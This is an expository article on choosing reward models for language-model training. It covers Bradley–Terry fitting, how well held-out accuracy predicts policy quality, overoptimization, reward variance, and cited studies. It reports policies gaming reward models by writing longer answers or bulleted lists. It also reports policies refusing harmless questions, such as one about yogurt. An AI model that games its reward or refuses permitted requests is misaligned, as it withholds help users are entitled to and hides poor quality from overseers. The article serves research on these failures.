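Unlike a protein's binding strength, the quality of a chatbot's answer can't be measured with an instrument, so people have to judge it. They are too slow to judge every answer a language model writes during training, so developers use a reward model instead. Developers usually choose among reward models by their accuracy on held-out human judgements.

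### From preferences to a policy

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, describe the standard way to fit a reward model. Each training example has a prompt $x$, an answer $y^+$ that someone preferred and an answer $y^-$ that they rejected. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

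$$P(y^+\text{ preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)]}}.$$

If a reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, the probability that the first is preferred is 73%. Training adjusts the model to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. Held-out accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, regardless of the size of the difference.

Developers then use the reward model in one of two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. The language model doesn't change. In policy training, the language model (the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the answers with above-average scores more probable. This repeats for hundreds or thousands of updates. Developers often add a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how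 far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started.

Best-of-n is like choosing from a pool of $n$ designs, and policy training is like a free search that follows the surrogate's slope.

### How a reward model differs from a simulator's surrogate

The conditions that made cross-validation work well for simulators mostly don't hold for reward models.

| Condition | Surrogate of a simulator | Reward model |
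|---|---|---|
| Labels | A number, the same on every run | A choice between two answers, which can vary between people |
| Training design | Chosen by the engineer, usually spread evenly | Whatever prompts and answers the developer could collect |
| Region of use | A box agreed in advance | Any text |
| Deployment distribution | Often known before fitting | Moves each time the policy changes |
| Checking a prediction | Run the simulator there | Ask people to compare new answers |

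Noisy labels affect a reward model's estimated accuracy more than its rank among other models. Suppose a quarter of the held-out labels are wrong at random. A reward model that orders 90% of pairs correctly will agree with 70% of the labels, and one that orders 80% correctly will agree with 65%. Both estimates are much too low and the gap between them has halved, but the better model still ranks first if there are enough pairs.

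Systematic errors in the labels are worse, because a reward model can learn them. Oprea and Bâra tested ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. None reached an AUC of 0.74 from the text alone. Adding four simple features (length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt and whether the answer is a refusal) raised the best score to 0.84. The features improved prediction of held-out preferences, but that doesn't show that a policy trained on the new scores would be better. A policy can easily learn to write longer answers or refuse more often without giving better answers.

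Weighting held-out answers by density ratios doesn't solve the problem of the moving distribution either. A developer can often calculate the ratios exactly, because language models assign a probability to every answer. But if an updated policy makes each word of a 100-word answer 5% more probable, the ratio for that answer is $1.05^{100}$, or about 130, so a few held-out answers would soon get nearly all the weight.

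### Low average error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* that, for a given data distribution that covers everything, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But they also prove that, for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret.

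Suppose a language model gives a certain worthless answer once in 10,000 times, and the best answer is worth 1. The reward model gives the worthless answer a score of 10 and scores every other answer correctly. Its average error is only 0.001, but a policy that maximises the score will always give the worthless answer.

A KL penalty may not prevent this. If a policy learns to always give an answer that initially had a probability of one in 10,000, its KL divergence from the initial policy is $\ln 10{,}000$, or about 9.2. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.92, much less than the 9 points by which the worthless answer outscores the best one. Fluri and colleagues show that the problem persists under this kind of regularisation in general.

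The guarantee is hard to use because it depends on the rarest answers. The reward model can score the worthless answer above the best one only if its errors on the two add up to at least 1. If neither answer is rarer than one in 10,000, the average error must be at least 0.0001, so a developer who got it below that would have ruled out this mistake. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, and most of them are far rarer than one in 10,000.

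But policy training may never find such an answer. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for a simplified policy that wrong scores on improbable answers have a negligible effect over a limited training time, because an answer influences each update in proportion to its probability. For the effect to stay negligible over longer training, the answer's probability must be exponentially smaller. Accuracy on the answers the policy already gives is therefore more reassuring for a short training run than for a long one.

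### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy training also uses the distances between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures these distances by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers the policy is likely to give.

Suppose that a policy gives three answers with equal probability, and two reward models score them as follows.

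| Answer | True quality | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Good | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |

Model A orders all three pairs correctly and B gets one wrong, but A's reward variance is only 0.00007, compared with 0.19 for B. In the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable weight per answer, training changes each weight at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. For the good answer, this rate is 0.0033 with A and 0.2 with B. The average true quality initially rises 40 times faster with B.

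If A's scores were multiplied by 50, the policy here would learn faster from A than from the other model, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling doesn't fully solve the problem, because a reward model may score good answers far above gibberish and still give nearly equal scores to everything the policy writes.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times longer. They also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, and fast with one that gets almost every pair wrong but gives a high score to one good answer.

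The variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. A reward model that gives clearly different scores to one language model's answers may give nearly equal scores to another's, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Razin and colleagues confirmed this by training several language models with four public reward models. The reward model that led to the highest true reward differed between language models.

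Some ranking errors help training. Suppose a policy gives the best answer (worth 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre answer (worth 0.8) 20% of the time, and answers worth −1 the rest of the time. If the reward model scores every answer correctly, the mediocre answer's weight initially grows about 17 times faster than the best answer's, because the policy gives it so much more often. Shang and colleagues prove that training can then stall at the mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer's weight grows, but a held-out test would still count that score as an error.

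These proofs use simplified policies and exact gradients, and they don't say how often developers meet such cases.

### How well accuracy predicts results

To find out how often accuracy selects the right reward model, researchers have to use several reward models and compare the results. They can't measure true human preference for every answer, so many of them treat another reward model's scores as the truth. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues fitted ten reward models to the same preferences after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as candidates, which gave 90 pairs. Razin and Shang each used one strong public reward model as the truth.

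*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the trained policy on mathematics, science, coding and conversation. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogues, compared the selected answers with reference answers from counsellors. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users.

The table shows the rank correlation between a reward model's held-out preference accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. PPO and RLOO are algorithms for training the policy. On-policy pairs contain answers written by the policy, and off-policy pairs contain answers from other sources.

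| Study | Reward models | Policies | Use | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | 1 | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| *PRMB* | 9 | 4 | Best-of-n | 0.70 (own benchmark), 0.63 (RewardBench 2) |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 6 | – | Best-of-n | 0.26 (own benchmark), 0.09 (two others) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | 1 | PPO | 0.61 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 6 | – | PPO | 0.37 (own benchmark), 0.03 and 0.14 (two others) |
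| Razin and colleagues | 6 | 1 | RLOO | 0.20 (on-policy pairs), −0.54 (off-policy pairs) |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | 4 | RLOO | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | 1 | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 (ordinary correlation) |

Each study has six to thirteen reward models, so each correlation is very uncertain. (The numbers of models for the two benchmarks are inferred from their coefficients.) The study that looks largest has 90 pairs, but they come from only ten models, so they are far from independent.

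### Picking the best of several answers

Accuracy works best as a criterion for choosing a reward model when the model will be used for best-of-n selection. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal in that setting, because the scores only have to be in the right order.

An imperfect reward model still does well if its errors are random. In one calculation, Wen and colleagues assume that true quality is normally distributed and that each score is the true quality plus independent normal noise. Under these assumptions, if the correlation between score and quality is $\rho$, the preference accuracy is $\tfrac12+\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. By the formula for the optimizer's curse, best-of-n then achieves a fraction $\rho$ of the improvement that a perfect reward model would.

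| Accuracy | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |

In this ideal case, accuracy ranks reward models perfectly, and a model that is right on 80% of pairs already provides most of the benefit. The observed correlation of 0.75 is lower because real errors aren't independent noise. Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce considerably different results.

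Best-of-n also stays fairly close to the original policy. Its KL divergence from that policy is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. The language model itself wrote the answers that best-of-n selects, so held-out pairs from similar models still resemble them.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced RewardBench 2, a benchmark of harder, previously unseen prompts. According to Lai and colleagues, Malik's team found that its scores correlated strongly with best-of-n performance but often didn't predict the results of policy training. The counselling study found a similarly high correlation for best-of-n, but its measure of success rewards answers that resemble a counsellor's wording, whether or not they are good counselling.

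Personalisation is the exception. Two benchmarks adapted from general preference data barely correlated with the best-of-n results, and the one built for personalisation correlated only slightly more. With six reward models, even a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

### Training a policy

In policy training, the correlations are generally lower and much less consistent. This may be partly because of how researchers made the candidates. Wen and colleagues' ten reward models had the same architecture and differed only in the number of reversed labels, so they probably made similar kinds of mistakes. Shang and colleagues chose thirteen reward models with a wide range of benchmark scores, and the correlation never reached 0.4. They ran each combination of reward model and policy three times, so noise in the training runs is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

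Lai and colleagues started from two generative reward models with nearly equal benchmark scores. Models of this kind write out their reasons before choosing an answer.

| Benchmark | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% |

Qwen3-8B was trained as the policy in two runs, one with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and the other with RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On outside tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

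To explain this, Lai and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, compare each reward model's reasons with reference reasons. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In one illustration, a reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic answer, but only because it contains a bulleted list. A policy trained on such scores can learn to write lists instead of sympathetic answers.

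A stricter score counted a choice as correct only if the reasons for it were also right. Across seven reward models, this score correlated with the policy's test results at 0.92 to 0.96, far above the correlations for ordinary accuracy.

Much of that gap comes from RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations calculated here from the published scores of the other six models are 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Those six are all versions of two Qwen3 models. Ordinary accuracy therefore ranked closely related models fairly well but missed the failure of a model from outside that group, much as LOO error is more reliable within a family of surrogates than between families. Six models are too few to settle the point, but the stricter score's advantage is probably smaller than the figures for all seven suggest, except in catching models like RRM-32B.

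*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports what looks like a practical case of low reward variance. An 8-billion-parameter reward model was very accurate on a fixed set of test answers, but it gave nearly the same score to all four answers in each group the policy wrote. A 1.7-billion-parameter model separated the answers better and trained the best policy in the comparison. The evidence on variance comes from only eight groups of answers. The paper recommends choosing a reward model by the quality of the policy it produces rather than by accuracy on a fixed test alone.

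Held-out tests should be more relevant to training methods that keep the answers fixed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared benchmark scores with the results of direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to a fixed set of ranked answers. Lai and colleagues object that these results may not apply to reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps generating new answers.

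### When training goes on too long

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this decline systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as the truth, fitted smaller ones to its preferences, and optimised against the smaller ones. The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the score from the smaller model kept rising. For best-of-n, they found that the gain in true reward was close to

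$$d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model.

With this formula, which of two reward models is better can depend on how hard the developer optimises. Suppose model A has $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, and model B has $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.1$.

| Distance $d$ | Answers per prompt | Gain with A | Gain with B |
|---|---|---|---|
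| 1 | About 6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | About 150 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | About 22,000 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

A single accuracy figure can't be correct for both ends of this table. To choose between A and B, a developer needs to know how far the policy will move, just as an engineer choosing a surrogate needs to know how far it must extrapolate.

Wen and colleagues found that accuracy doesn't predict how much true reward will decline. Optimising against their other reward models caused almost no drop when one model served as the true reward, but nearly every candidate eventually caused a clear drop when a different model did, even at similar levels of accuracy.

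A fixed reward model can become less reliable as the policy changes. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), a reward model judged whether a simulated robot had completed its task, and the simulator recorded whether it really had. After about 300 updates, true success stopped improving and later fell. The reward model's precision, the share of attempts it called successful that really were, also began to drop. Because the attempts it was judging had changed, a precision measured before training would have been out of date by then.

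### A reward for refusing harmless questions

A case from October 2026 shows how a reward model can be wrong in a way its own data are unlikely to reveal. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained policies that users can steer by stating how much they care about harmlessness and helpfulness. The harmlessness reward model was trained on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. After training the policies, the researchers scored the same answers again with reward models that had not been used in the training.

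When told to put harmlessness first, the policies refused safe questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model gave these refusals high scores, while the held-out reward model penalised them. The policies that gave most weight to harmlessness did worse on both objectives when scored by the held-out model.

The problem did not appear on a second dataset, BeaverTails, whose prompts are harmful and should be refused. The training reward model had probably learned to prefer refusals from examples in which refusing was right. Held-out pairs from the same source would have supported that preference, because few of them would include a refusal of a harmless request.

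Lee and colleagues also compared several training methods under both the reward models used in training and the held-out ones. Their own method led under both. Another method, Rewards-in-Context, did well under the training reward models but very badly under the held-out ones on both datasets. It teaches the policy to reproduce particular reward values, which may have tied it too closely to the models that supplied them.

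A held-out reward model can be wrong, and it can share mistakes with the first reward model, as a validation oracle can. Disagreement between the two is still a useful warning. A developer can find it without new human labels and then read the answers on which the models disagree.

### Testing on the policy's own answers

Held-out pairs may not resemble the answers a policy generates, so one remedy is to test the reward model on pairs from that policy. Razin and colleagues' experiment gives this some support. They fitted five reward models to preference data in which between 0% and 100% of the prompts had answers generated by the starting policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. They made a sixth by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. They then used each of the six models to train the same policy.

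The last column ranks the true improvement after one pass through the training prompts. It is calculated here from the rank correlations that Razin and colleagues report.

| On-policy share of training prompts | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Rank by true improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
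| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

Among the five ordinary reward models, the one with the highest off-policy accuracy led to the smallest improvement, although its lead in accuracy was tiny. The one with the highest on-policy accuracy led to the third-largest improvement.

The artificial sixth model makes accuracy look like a worse criterion than it was. Without that model, the rank correlation with true improvement is 0.6 for on-policy accuracy and −0.3 for off-policy accuracy. Reward variance also has a correlation of 0.6, because it ranks the five ordinary models in the same order as on-policy accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that variance matters when someone deliberately removes it, but not that variance is a better criterion than on-policy accuracy for ordinary reward models.

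The ranking also depends on when training stops. In the first few passes, some ordinary reward models improved the policy faster than the true reward did. With longer training, the improvement from ordinary reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse. Reward models that were accurate only on off-policy answers were especially prone to this.

Wen and colleagues found a smaller benefit from on-policy pairs. For PPO, accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated with the results at 0.65, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for answers from three other models and 0.61 for the benchmark's original mixture. For best-of-n, the correlation was highest for the original mixture, at 0.75, and lowest for the policy's own answers, at 0.64. The on-policy answers came from the policy before training, so they may not resemble what it writes after PPO.

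The quality of the answers mattered more than their source. The most informative pairs compared a top answer with a middling one for PPO, and a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n. PPO moves the policy further towards highly rated answers than best-of-n does, so the reward model has to judge those answers correctly. Design researchers hold out high-scoring designs for a similar reason.

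The prompts used to measure accuracy also matter. In best-of-n selection, results on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with the reward model's accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with its accuracy on other kinds of prompt. With PPO, matching the prompts to the task did not consistently help, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt changes the answers to others.

Collecting five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Wen and colleagues also tested calibration error, which measures how closely a reward model's predicted probabilities match how often its choices are right. It had almost no relation to the results, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO, so a well-calibrated reward model is not necessarily a good choice for training.

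Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy doesn't count a wrong ranking as a mistake if the reward model scores every rejected answer in the example below the policy's average score, because training usually won't make such answers more probable. This measure generally predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy and led to lower regret, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

New human comparisons of the trained policies' answers measure the resulting policies directly, as an audit does for designs. About 400 comparisons are enough to estimate, to within five percentage points, how often people prefer one policy to another. But the developer must first train a policy with each reward model, and Shang and colleagues' main comparison alone took 156 training runs.
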